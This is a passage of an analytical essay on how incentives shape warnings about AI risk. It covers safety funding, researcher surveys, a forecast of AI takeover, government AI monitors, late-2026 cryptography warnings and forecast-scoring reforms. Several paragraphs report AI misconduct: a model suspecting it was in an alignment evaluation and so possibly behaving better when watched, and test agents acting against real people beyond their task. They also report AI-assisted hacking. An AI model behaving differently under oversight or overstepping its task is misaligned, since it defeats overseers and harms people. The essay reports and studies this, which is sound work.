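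Research grants are larger, but small by the industry's standards. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical safety research, planning to spend about $40 million. In January 2026 Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, gave US$700,000 to support Hinton's safety work, according to the University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026). Anthropic's sale of shares raised more than $80 billion, over 2,000 times the $40 million programme.

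This comparison exaggerates the difference, because that programme was only one source of funds and Anthropic will spend some of its $80 billion on safety. But even if safety research everywhere received 50 times as much as the programme, the total of $2 billion would be only a fortieth of what Anthropic raised in one sale. Owain Evans, who runs the safety research group Truthful AI, told BetaKit in *The Hinton Lectures return as AI's safety cracks widen* that "a lot less is going into safety" than into making AI more powerful. He has an interest in saying so, but the figures support his claim.

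Even with every company's accounts, it would be hard to calculate an exact ratio of spending on safety to spending on product development, because the same work can count as both. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers can make it less likely to give dangerous advice and also makes it a better product.

Ng could still be right even though the field is small, since even a small grant can matter a great deal to the person who receives it. With so few donors, researchers may try to guess what a donor wants to hear, which isn't obvious. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and his stake should be worth billions of dollars, according to a New York Times article quoted by Jacobine (2026) in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. He has also said publicly that AI is advancing too quickly for society to control. A researcher who wanted to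 please him might sound more alarmed about AI in general but less critical of Anthropic.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could become another major donor. Its chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) that the company's reorganization had given it access to "significant resources". Those resources are mostly OpenAI shares. Some safety advocates fear that grants from AI companies and their foundations will make critics reluctant to attack the donors. If they are right, more safety funding could lead to more research but fewer warnings.

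### Incentive, selection or knowledge

Safety researchers are generally more worried about AI than other AI researchers are. Ng's explanation is that safety careers reward alarm. Other possible explanations are that worried people choose the field and that people who study the danger closely find good reasons to worry.

Selection alone can make safety researchers much more worried than other AI researchers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI researchers are very worried, and half of them go into safety research, but only 5% of the other 900 do. The safety field then has 50 worried people and 45 who are not, so 53% of it is worried, compared with under 6% of everyone else, though nobody has exaggerated or learned anything. Outsiders should not treat the 53% as something the field discovered, because those 50 people held the same opinion before they joined.

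If selection explains the difference, interviews with students would show that future safety researchers were already worried when they chose their field, and their estimates would change little afterwards. If knowledge explains it, their estimates would rise as they studied the subject, and so would those of intelligent outsiders who spent enough time on the same arguments. Researchers who know more should also make better predictions about things that can be checked soon, such as what next year's models will be able to do.

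If incentives shape what people say about AI risk, their statements should change when their employer or funder changes. Someone who moves from a safety charity to an AI company should sound calmer within months, even without new evidence. If people are consciously exaggerating, their public estimates of risk should also be higher than their private ones. The gradual process that Ng describes would raise both estimates, so researchers could detect it only by following people over time.

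Selection also affects groups that seem neutral. A professional forecaster who becomes convinced that AI may kill everyone might leave to work on the problem, and the remaining forecasters will be less worried on average. Likewise, when Coxon and Sharma resigned from Anthropic, the average level of alarm among its employees fell slightly, even though nobody had changed their mind.

### What researchers say when asked

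Nathan and Hyams conducted fifteen long interviews with AI and biotechnology researchers, most of them in the United States and many very senior. They did not seek a representative sample. They submitted their paper in January 2021, so the interviews took place before ChatGPT made AI a political issue.

The interviewees saw economic incentives as the main influence on research culture, but some ignored policy because they found it dull and enjoyed building things. One senior AI researcher said he would rather not think about policy because it was "boring and distressing". He also thought that only a small minority took the arguments about misaligned AI seriously. Another researcher said that computer scientists knew somebody would have to create laws to control AI, but assumed it was "somebody else's job". These remarks are some evidence for selection, since they suggest that people who choose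 to work on catastrophic risk are unusual to begin with.

Many interviewees said they cared about such matters but their colleagues did not. Nathan and Hyams offer two possible explanations. Scientists may care more than they admit to one another, a form of reticence, or people who care may have been more willing to be interviewed. One interviewee gave a public-spirited reason for silence, saying that warning the world about a destructive new technology encourages people to explore it.

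A much larger survey by University College London asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries the open question "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that over 4,000 people took part and that her team sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Only 3.4% mentioned existential risk. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%) were more common. Keeping AI aligned with human values or under control appeared in 4.0% of answers, advanced AI in 2.0%, and a loss of human agency in 1.0%. Added to the 3.4% for existential risk, these figures suggest that at most about 10% of answers raised concern about powerful AI escaping human control. The total may overstate the share because the percentages for all topics add up to well over 100, so some answers must have counted under several topics.

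When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something equally bad.

Both results can be accurate. A researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance that criminals will misuse AI may well name misuse as her main worry, especially if criminals are already doing so. She would then be counted as concerned about extinction only if she were asked for its probability. An open question also shows what people have in mind without prompting. To answer a direct question about extinction, they have to give a number for something they may never have considered, and that number can depend heavily on the wording. Karanam's survey is therefore good evidence that extinction does not preoccupy most AI researchers,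 but not that they think it very unlikely. Her article also dates from 2025, before the public resignations and letters of 2026.

In her survey, the share of respondents who mentioned existential risk was about the same in universities and in industry. If company salaries strongly discouraged people from thinking about extinction, we would expect a lower share in industry. But only about 126 people (3.4% of 3,718) mentioned it, too few to reveal a modest difference.

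Anthropic compared its staff with the public in *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026). Of the employees who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Three explanations fit this gap. Employees may know about unreleased models, they probably joined because they expected AI to become powerful, and they own shares that will be worth more if it does. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so better knowledge of current products doesn't explain much of the gap. The question was about a scientific achievement, so the answers show that employees expect faster progress but don't show that they are more afraid.

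In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. Superforecasters have less at stake, since few of them depend on AI for a living. If the experts were exaggerating AI's progress to help their careers, their date should have been earlier than the superforecasters', but it was slightly later.

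In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38%. Months of discussion, with prizes for persuasive arguments, hardly narrowed the gap. This counts against the simplest version of the view that experts worry more because they know more, since the superforecasters heard the experts' arguments and remained unconvinced. The gap is equally consistent with experts having incentives to warn and with worried people being more likely to enter the field. The experts might also know things that are hard to convey in written arguments, such as how often models behave in ways nobody intended.

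### Comparing signed and anonymous statements

An experiment could test whether AI researchers understate or exaggerate the risk of catastrophe in public. An organization would ask them to estimate the chance of a specific catastrophe by a specific date. It would tell a randomly chosen half that it would publish their answers with their names, and the others would answer anonymously. Higher anonymous estimates would suggest that researchers understate the risk in public, while higher named estimates would suggest that they exaggerate it.

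Employees of AI companies might lower their estimates when they have to sign them, while people who depend on safety grants might raise theirs, and the two shifts could offset each other in the average. The organization should therefore report the results separately by employer and funding source. It should also count refusals, because a researcher who won't answer under her own name is being reticent too.

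Employees may not trust a promise of anonymity, particularly if they once signed a secret agreement. Survey researchers address this with *randomized response*. Each person privately flips a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. A "yes" therefore doesn't prove what anyone believes. Suppose the question is whether the risk exceeds 10%, and 60% of people say yes. About 50 of those 60 percentage points come from people whose coin landed heads. The other 10 come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20% of all respondents believe the risk exceeds 10%.

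None of the surveys described here tested whether AI researchers change their estimates when they have to sign them. Caviola's study of 500 AI researchers measured how much they worried about criticism.

Open letters provide a rough substitute. In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI published "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their companies to refuse certain military uses of AI. It had 666 signatures by 28 February, according to *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). The organizers checked that the signers were current employees but let them hide their names from the public. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes the letter's argument that pressure on the companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

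The share of signers who hide their names gives some idea of how risky they think it is to speak. All four OpenAI employees who signed the right-to-warn letter in June 2024 did so anonymously, which suggests they were very nervous. But letters leave out everyone who didn't sign, and they can't be used to detect exaggeration, because every signer endorses the same words. Anonymity can also free people to attack warnings. For example, the colleague who insulted Bostrom in Etzioni's article was anonymous.

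### Christiano's three-year warning

On 9 November 2026, Paul Christiano opened a series of lectures in Toronto by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems with their own goals would be in charge and people could no longer stop them. Christiano helped invent training AI on human feedback and later led safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee.

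Selection cannot explain the OpenAI board member's warning, because he has worked on AI safety for years and was long known for expecting gradual progress that people could make safe, as Semafor notes. He attributes his change of mind to evidence, including hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems produced in about a month. Incentives could have pushed him either way. A board member has reasons not to embarrass the company, and commenters on his statement about joining understood that he had softened its tone for that reason, though the lectures were blunter. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they have better security, and admitted that few people share this view.

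His estimates show how easily a warning becomes simpler and more alarming when other people repeat it. In September he put the risk of losing control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. In Toronto he said that a takeover within three years was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). Only the 15% allowed for people slowing AI down, so the second figure doesn't prove that his overall estimate had more than tripled. The claim in the subheading of Wells's article, that AI "will probably kill most of us", is stronger than either estimate.

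A week later, in the interview published by Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, Christiano said the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". In Constantin's headline, this became "about 10%". But the phrase may be consistent with his earlier estimate of 4%, which is proportionally closer to 10% than to 1% (10% is 2.5 times 4%, while 4% is four times 1%). He may have raised his estimate or described the same one more loosely.

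Because the warning has a date, many critics will say Christiano was wrong if no takeover has happened by November 2029, even though his September estimate gave that outcome an 85% chance. Suppose a listener now thinks it equally likely that the risk is 15% and that there is no risk. Three years without a takeover should lower her confidence in Christiano's estimate only from 50% to 46%. If she had taken him to mean an unconditional 50% chance of takeover, it should fall to 33%. The public is likely to judge him by the more dramatic number because it will remember that one.

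His most alarming estimate, the coin flip, assumes that AI development continues at full speed. If governments or companies slow it, the estimate no longer applies, and he can say that the warning helped. That might be true, as it might have been true of Israel's mobilization in May 1973. But because of this condition, only a takeover, or three years of full-speed development without one, would test the estimate.

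People who dismiss AI take the same kind of risk when they make definite claims. Dan Luu checked the record of a prominent sceptic in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew from $165 billion that year to $201 billion in 2025. Luu could check the claim because it described the condition of a specific company. He could not have scored a sceptic who said only that AI was overhyped, or a warner who said only that it could be dangerous.

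## Government monitors of AI

Companies and researchers mostly choose whether to warn about AI, but for several public bodies, warning is part of the job. After an AI disaster, people would ask what these monitors had known, as they ask a weather service about a tornado it missed.

### What the monitors can see and publish

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research organization within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests advanced models before release and publishes research reports.

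Its American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). As Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, the president ordered federal agencies in September to replace "AI" with "SI". The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

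Few outsiders see as much as the center does, but it now publishes little of what it sees. It has stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press report of 8 November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and Congress began asking why in August. The center has since invited comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), but the guide covers how to test models, not the results of the tests. White House officials also announced a voluntary testing framework on 3 August without disclosing the document or the measures it uses, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). The framework still had not been released on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

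The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has stronger legal powers. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and fine the developers. A panel of independent scientists can also send the office a "qualified alert" about a model it suspects is dangerous. These alerts go to the office rather than the public, and the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets.

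National cybersecurity agencies, such as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and America's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), mainly watch for attacks. The US National Security Agency (NSA) protects America's classified networks but also breaks other countries' codes. These agencies can draw on secret intelligence and reports from victims, so they often publish advice without the evidence behind it.

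### Why they might over-warn

If a model passes a monitor's tests and then helps someone carry out an attack, the monitor has visibly failed. But if the monitor raises a needless alarm, any delay mostly hurts the developer. The monitor therefore has a lower threshold for warning than the public would choose.

Frightening findings can also help a small agency ask for money. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and the Associated Press reports that even OpenAI has urged policymakers to give it more. Tests on models without safeguards may add to the impression of exaggeration. They usefully show the worst a model could do, but a reader could mistake that for what the model is likely to do after release.

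### Why they might under-warn

Monitors also need developers' cooperation. The American agreements are voluntary, so a company that disliked the center's findings could stop providing early access. The center is the industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government, so it has to maintain good relations with the companies it tests. The EU AI Office depends less on goodwill, but it is part of the European Commission, which also wants European AI companies to grow.

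Governments can pressure monitors more directly. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it influence and money. The center's director lost his job within days of being hired in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. These departures may be unrelated to the center's findings, but a center without a permanent head is poorly placed to defend unwelcome findings.

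A monitor can also be blamed for its own tests. In August AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most evaluation work around the end of September, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The pause was sensible, but a monitor is more likely to miss something while it isn't testing. Fear of blame evidently did not stop AISI from disclosing the incident.

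When warnings are secret, it is hard to tell whether a monitor failed to warn or was ignored. If CAISSI privately told a company that its model was dangerous, and the company released it anyway and caused a disaster, it would look to the public as if CAISSI had given no warning.

### The cryptography warnings of late 2026

Much of the internet's encryption relies on RSA or elliptic curves, methods based on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. A large quantum computer could solve them, so NIST has approved replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. Several of the replacements are based on problems about regular grids of points, called lattices. In June 2026 President Trump gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish switching, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems.

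On 30 November Anthropic published a new attack, found by an AI model, on some lattice problems. It had shared the results two weeks earlier with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside experts. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the panel concluded that the attack fell far short of breaking NIST's standards. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. The panel expected the attack to improve soon, but advised organizations to keep switching to the standards because a quantum computer could break the older methods with far less effort.

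Two days later, American officials issued a much vaguer warning about different discoveries. A joint statement by the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA separately told operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods.

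The officials denied only that the threat was both immediate and widespread, if their words are taken literally. Their statement would still be true if the threat were immediate for only a few systems, or if it would reach everyone in two years. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, notes that some people took the NSA's advice to mean that all cryptography was broken, others that everything was fine, and others that it depended.

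Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, tried to infer what the NSA knew from the methods it told operators to remove. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded that common 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Garrett cautions that the NSA typically recommends only one method of each kind, so a method missing from its approved list isn't necessarily insecure.

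Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, told people "do not ignore this." He then "walked back" his warning, as Shostack (2026) puts it in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, and told them to follow the NSA's guidelines. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advice. The price of bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, fell sharply.

On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results Anthropic reported and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards, but it urged organizations to switch to them faster. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that this confidence seems to be about the published lattice attack. NIST did not say which older methods the private discoveries had weakened.

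A Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), then reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Its two unnamed sources said the agency was also considering security clearances for such work and a right to see important findings first. One said Anthropic had been on hold since October. The company still published its lattice results in November, so the pause evidently did not cover everything it had finished.

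On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, and said these "aren't an immediate threat to the public". The statement did not mention a pause. The companies had consulted the government closely about what to disclose, and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

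### Whether the advice to hurry was reasonable

Organizations had to replace the older methods anyway, so if no attack comes, the false alarm will have added only the expense of hurrying. Suppose being caught by an attack before switching is 50 times as bad as hurrying for nothing. By the threshold formula, organizations should then hurry if the chance of such an attack is above 1/51, or about 2%. The officials could therefore have been right to urge speed even if they thought an attack unlikely.

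Soghoian worries that hurrying will do more harm than this suggests. He compares the rush to the Y2K upgrades, but without their years of planning and testing, and warns that a hasty switch could take down important systems. If a miss is only five times as bad as a rushed switch, the threshold rises to 1/6, or about 17%. An organization can't judge whether it has passed that threshold without some idea of how likely an attack is and which of its systems are vulnerable.

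Officials had a good reason to withhold some details. Unlike a tornado warning, a warning that names a weak encryption method can do harm even when it is correct, because it tells attackers where to look. The simple threshold formula leaves out this harm. However, the vagueness may have hidden less than officials hoped. Valsorda published his deduction on the day of the warning, and a foreign intelligence agency could presumably have made the same one. People who run ordinary websites had a harder time working out what to do.

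### Which error each party had reason to fear

The parties haven't said which error they feared most. The table infers it from what each had to lose.

| Party | Error it probably feared most | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | A miss | A foreign power could read American secrets |
| NIST | A false alarm about its new standards | Organizations might delay switching to them |
| CIRG | Both | Other cryptographers would remember a mistake in either direction |
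| Anthropic and OpenAI | A miss | They had known of the weaknesses before any attack |
| Shafi Goldwasser | A miss | Attackers might find weaknesses before defenders did |

The NSA's public advice is consistent with a fear of misses, but the agency also breaks codes, so it could benefit from weaknesses that nobody fixes. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about these weaknesses. The agency's advice to abandon the affected methods is some evidence that it put protecting American secrets first, at least for the government's own networks.

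Security experts had also just criticized Anthropic for the opposite error. Matishak and Martin describe a backlash against its lattice announcement, which concerned an attack that nobody could use. A company accused of alarmism might be expected to word its next warning mildly, as the joint statement did five days later, but the government's involvement could explain the wording equally well. The labs' plans are better evidence of what they believed. They are bringing forward the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, and they probably wouldn't take on that much work if they didn't take the danger seriously.

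*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), by the cryptographer and Turing Award winner Goldwasser, argues for careful disclosure but against slowing research. She wrote that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument approvingly, although they had reportedly paused their own research. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work should proceed.

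The dates support Goldwasser's view. One Reuters source said some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If so, Chinese developers could match the American models of early December by March 2027, when even Anthropic and OpenAI may still be replacing their encryption. Equally capable models might not find the same weaknesses, and a pause would at least prevent new American discoveries from leaking. But a pause would also stop the labs from finding problems that defenders need to know about.

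Secrecy also affected independent experts. Soghoian understands that those who know the details are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak. Their silence therefore doesn't show that they think the official warnings were adequate.

If no attack follows a warning, critics may say that officials frightened bitcoin investors for nothing. Officials might hesitate to warn next time, as some people think the World Health Organization did after swine flu.

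### Warnings about attacks and failing oversight

Other official warnings that autumn concerned attacks already under way. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

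An agency that reports attacks it has already seen runs little risk of a false alarm, but its warning comes too late for the first victims. Both agencies described activity that had started about two months earlier. They may have needed that time to tell a trend from a few unusual cases.

The NCSC also told people how worried to be. It said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. This makes the warning more useful and makes it harder to accuse the NCSC of alarmism. It also implies that many victims were partly to blame, which helps the NCSC because people might otherwise accuse it of warning them too late.

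AISI's December warning was about the future of oversight. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) examined how easily people or other AI systems can catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. In May, AISI had forecast that such oversight would probably get harder unless somebody intervened. Its later tests of unreleased models showed that many of the properties that make oversight possible were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The paper's companion article, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), describes a test in which an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would, so a good result is less reassuring.

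The finding casts doubt on AISI's own tests and is unflattering to developers whose cooperation the institute needs, which shows that dependence on developers does not always keep monitors quiet. However, AISI arguably also has an interest in making oversight sound difficult, because that makes its work seem more necessary.

### Whether anyone could count their errors

AISI's two reports are the closest any of these bodies has come to a record of its accuracy. AISI made a forecast in May and compared it with results in December, which suggested that the warning had been, if anything, too mild. But the forecast's wording, "likely to get harder", gives no probability or rate, and AISI judged its own forecast, so the reports fall far short of the tornado statistics that the National Weather Service has to report.

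CAISSI could build a more systematic record from its 40 evaluations if it published a dated prediction for each model. Even then, disasters alone would provide little evidence of whether its predictions were accurate. If every model had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of seeing none among 40 models would be about 67%. If the true risk were ten times lower, that chance would be about 96%. Seeing no disasters would do little to distinguish between these two levels of risk, so the center would also need to predict more common events, such as whether users will get around a particular safeguard within a month.

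The cyberattack warnings would be hard to include in such a record because, as reported, they described what was happening without predicting how many attacks would follow. The officials' cryptography warning would be even harder to include. It did not specify which methods were weak or when someone might exploit them, so almost any outcome would be consistent with it.

CIRG asked AI labs to report which systems they tried to break, which ones resisted, and how much effort they spent on each. Without a record of the failed attempts, outsiders can't tell whether a newly discovered weakness was the one success in five attempts or in five thousand.

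## Remedies and the evidence for them

A reform that doesn't improve forecasters' evidence or analysis can only trade misses for false alarms, or the reverse, as Tetlock and Mellers point out. That trade is worthwhile only if the warning threshold is too high or too low.

### Scoring forecasts

A scoring rule stops critics from punishing misses more than false alarms, or the reverse, because it fixes the penalty in advance and applies whatever happens. The usual one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

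Suppose an analyst believes there is a 30% chance that a government will fall this year. If she reports 30%, her score will be 0.49 if it falls and 0.09 if it survives, so she expects 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If she plays the danger down to 10%, she expects 0.25, and if she plays it up to 50%, she also expects 0.25. For a belief p and a report r, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

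She can't change the first part, which reflects how uncertain the event is. The second part is zero only if she reports what she believes. Without the squaring, she would expect a lower, and so better, score for saying 0% (0.30) than for an honest 30% (0.42).

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament of this kind from 2010 to 2015. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, trained its volunteers, put them in groups and gave more weight to forecasts from those with the best records. The agencies also opened a prediction market on their classified network, where staff traded points on events such as a North Korean nuclear test. A price of 0.6 for a contract that pays one point if a test occurs implies a 60% chance of a test. About 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts there, according to Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles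 to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*.

It is less clear how much better these methods were than ordinary analysis. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, took 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports and put the same questions to the market. The market's probabilities were on average 11.4 percentage points closer to the truth. But the reports' probabilities were five experienced readers' estimates of what the reports meant. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, found that these readers' own forecasts, made alone before they read the reports, were about as accurate as the market's (Brier scores of 0.194 and 0.188). The probabilities they read into the reports were less accurate, at 0.252. The market's advantage may therefore have come more from the reports'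 vague wording than from worse forecasting by the analysts. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* also calls it a misconception that superforecasters outperformed intelligence analysts by 30%, since part of that gap came from a better way of combining forecasts.

The agencies made little use of either method. One official estimated that analysts had cited the market in only 10 to 20 finished reports before its funding ran out in 2020. Samotin and colleagues asked 25 national security professionals, most of whom already knew forecasting projects well, how such projects could become permanent. The obstacles they raised included bureaucratic politics (60%), decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities (56%) and ignorance of how accurate the methods were (48%). Fear of blame was one obstacle among several, and it came up as part of bureaucratic politics. One interviewee thought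 mid-level officials would be apprehensive about numerical forecasts "because it would create accounts of where they were inaccurate". Another had assumed that people who used the market "did not have an actual job".

Forecasters can also manipulate a score. Tetlock and Mellers describe managers at the food company Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose each year, so they changed the timing of shipments to ensure the increase. A manager of analysts could add easy questions or reclassify errors as "almost right" to raise their scores.

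Forecasts of rare catastrophes are the hardest to score fairly. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of 20 unrelated disasters a 1% chance. There is an 82% chance that none happens, in which case a rival who said 0% every time gets a better score. If one does happen, a rival who said 5% every time beats them both. Honest forecasts get the best Brier scores on average, but with so few outcomes, whoever dismissed the danger will usually score better. Scoring people on more common events helps only if the same people are good at forecasting both kinds, and Tetlock and Mellers warn that they may not be.

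For events that happen often enough, scoring is the most direct way to discourage both exaggeration and understatement, but it doesn't determine what the warning threshold should be.

### Judging the process instead of the outcome

A forecaster can do everything right and still be wrong. *Process accountability* means judging forecasters by how they reached a forecast, while *outcome accountability* means judging them by how accurate it was. Standards that the US Director of National Intelligence issued in 2007 mostly concern process. Under them, analysts should describe the reliability of their sources, express uncertainty properly and consider alternative explanations.

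Tetlock and Mellers warn that analysts judged only by outcomes may copy the consensus, on the theory that "they can't fire all of us", while those judged only by process may put their effort into looking rigorous. Tetlock and Mellers suggest experimenting with mixtures of the two, and they want managers to say how many false alarms they will accept to avoid one miss. In their paper on intelligence agencies, they add that politicians of both parties should agree before the next failure on how to measure accuracy, so that neither side can choose a standard afterwards.

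The largest experiment took place in the last year of the IARPA tournament. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned 1,850 forecasters to process accountability, outcome accountability or an equal mixture. All received the same training and could answer up to 137 questions on world affairs over ten months. The average forecast scored 0.277 in the outcome group, 0.297 in the mixed group and 0.330 in the process group. These are Brier scores that add up the errors for every possible answer, so they run from 0 (perfect) to 2. But the process group wrote explanations that were more useful to other forecasters, so an organization that wants its staff to learn from each other may do best with a mixture.

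Half of each process score came from behaviour such as how often people updated their forecasts and how many links they cited. Chang and colleagues kept the exact formula secret. An agency could hardly keep its formula secret for years, and analysts who knew it could improve their scores by pasting in links.

Other experiments suggest that the better kind of accountability depends on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) found that process accountability led to better judgments than outcome accountability on simple tasks but not on complex ones. *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) pooled nine experiments and found no overall difference, but process accountability worked better on simple tasks and outcome accountability on complex ones, which probably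 include most forecasting. The results varied widely, however, and the review lists identical group sizes (207 and 215) for two unrelated experiments, which looks like a copying error.

These experiments measured performance, but the main argument for judging process is that it protects forecasters from unfair blame. None of Chang's volunteers faced an inquiry or risked losing a job. The protection also depends on reviewers ignoring the outcome, which people find difficult, as the drawbridge experiment showed. An agency could avoid the problem by having reviewers assess a sample of forecasts before anyone knows the results. After a disaster, it could give outside experts the original evidence mixed with files from similar cases in which no disaster followed, without saying which was which. That would be hard for a famous disaster but fairly easy for a missed tornado.

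### Separating the probability from the decision

At L'Aquila, the same meeting assessed the danger and served to reassure the public. An international commission that Italy convened after the earthquake recommended that officials decide in advance what precautions to take at each level of earthquake probability. Italy's geophysics institute then built a system that calculates the chance of strong earthquakes over the coming week and reports it to the Department of Civil Protection, which decides what to do.

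Separating the forecast from the decision should reduce the pressure on scientists to misstate a probability. Even during a swarm of tremors, the chance of a major earthquake in the next week rarely exceeds a few percent. A scientist who has to answer "safe" or "not safe" risks blame for either a miss or a false alarm. Answering "1%" lets the scientist be honest and leaves someone else to weigh the consequences.

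But critics can still blame the official, as the mayors in Garfagnana seem to have feared, even though Italy had already started to separate the roles of scientist and official. Separation therefore moves the pressure from the scientist to the official. It helps more if the official publishes thresholds in advance, for example by promising to open shelters when the probability reaches 1% and evacuate weak buildings when it reaches 5%. An official who follows that rule can cite it when criticised for a miss or a false alarm, but may come to apply it as automatically as Italian offices reportedly issued flood alerts.

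Officials can also misquote the scientists. The simplest solution is to publish the scientists' probability at the same time as the official's decision, so that anyone can see whether the two are consistent.

### Anonymous channels and routine requests

People are more willing to warn anonymously, so Caviola and colleagues propose institutions that would publish experts' estimates, arguments and evidence, and describe their expertise, but keep their names secret. Anonymity would remove the experts' fear of looking foolish after a false alarm.

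Anonymity would also remove a good reason to be careful. An anonymous expert could raise ten baseless alarms without harming their reputation, and readers wouldn't know to discount the eleventh. Someone with a grudge or a financial interest could use the channel too. An administrator could reduce these problems by checking each person's credentials and giving them a permanent pseudonym, so that readers could see how accurate "Expert 14" had been. In a small field, though, a description such as "biosecurity specialist at a large AI company" may identify someone.

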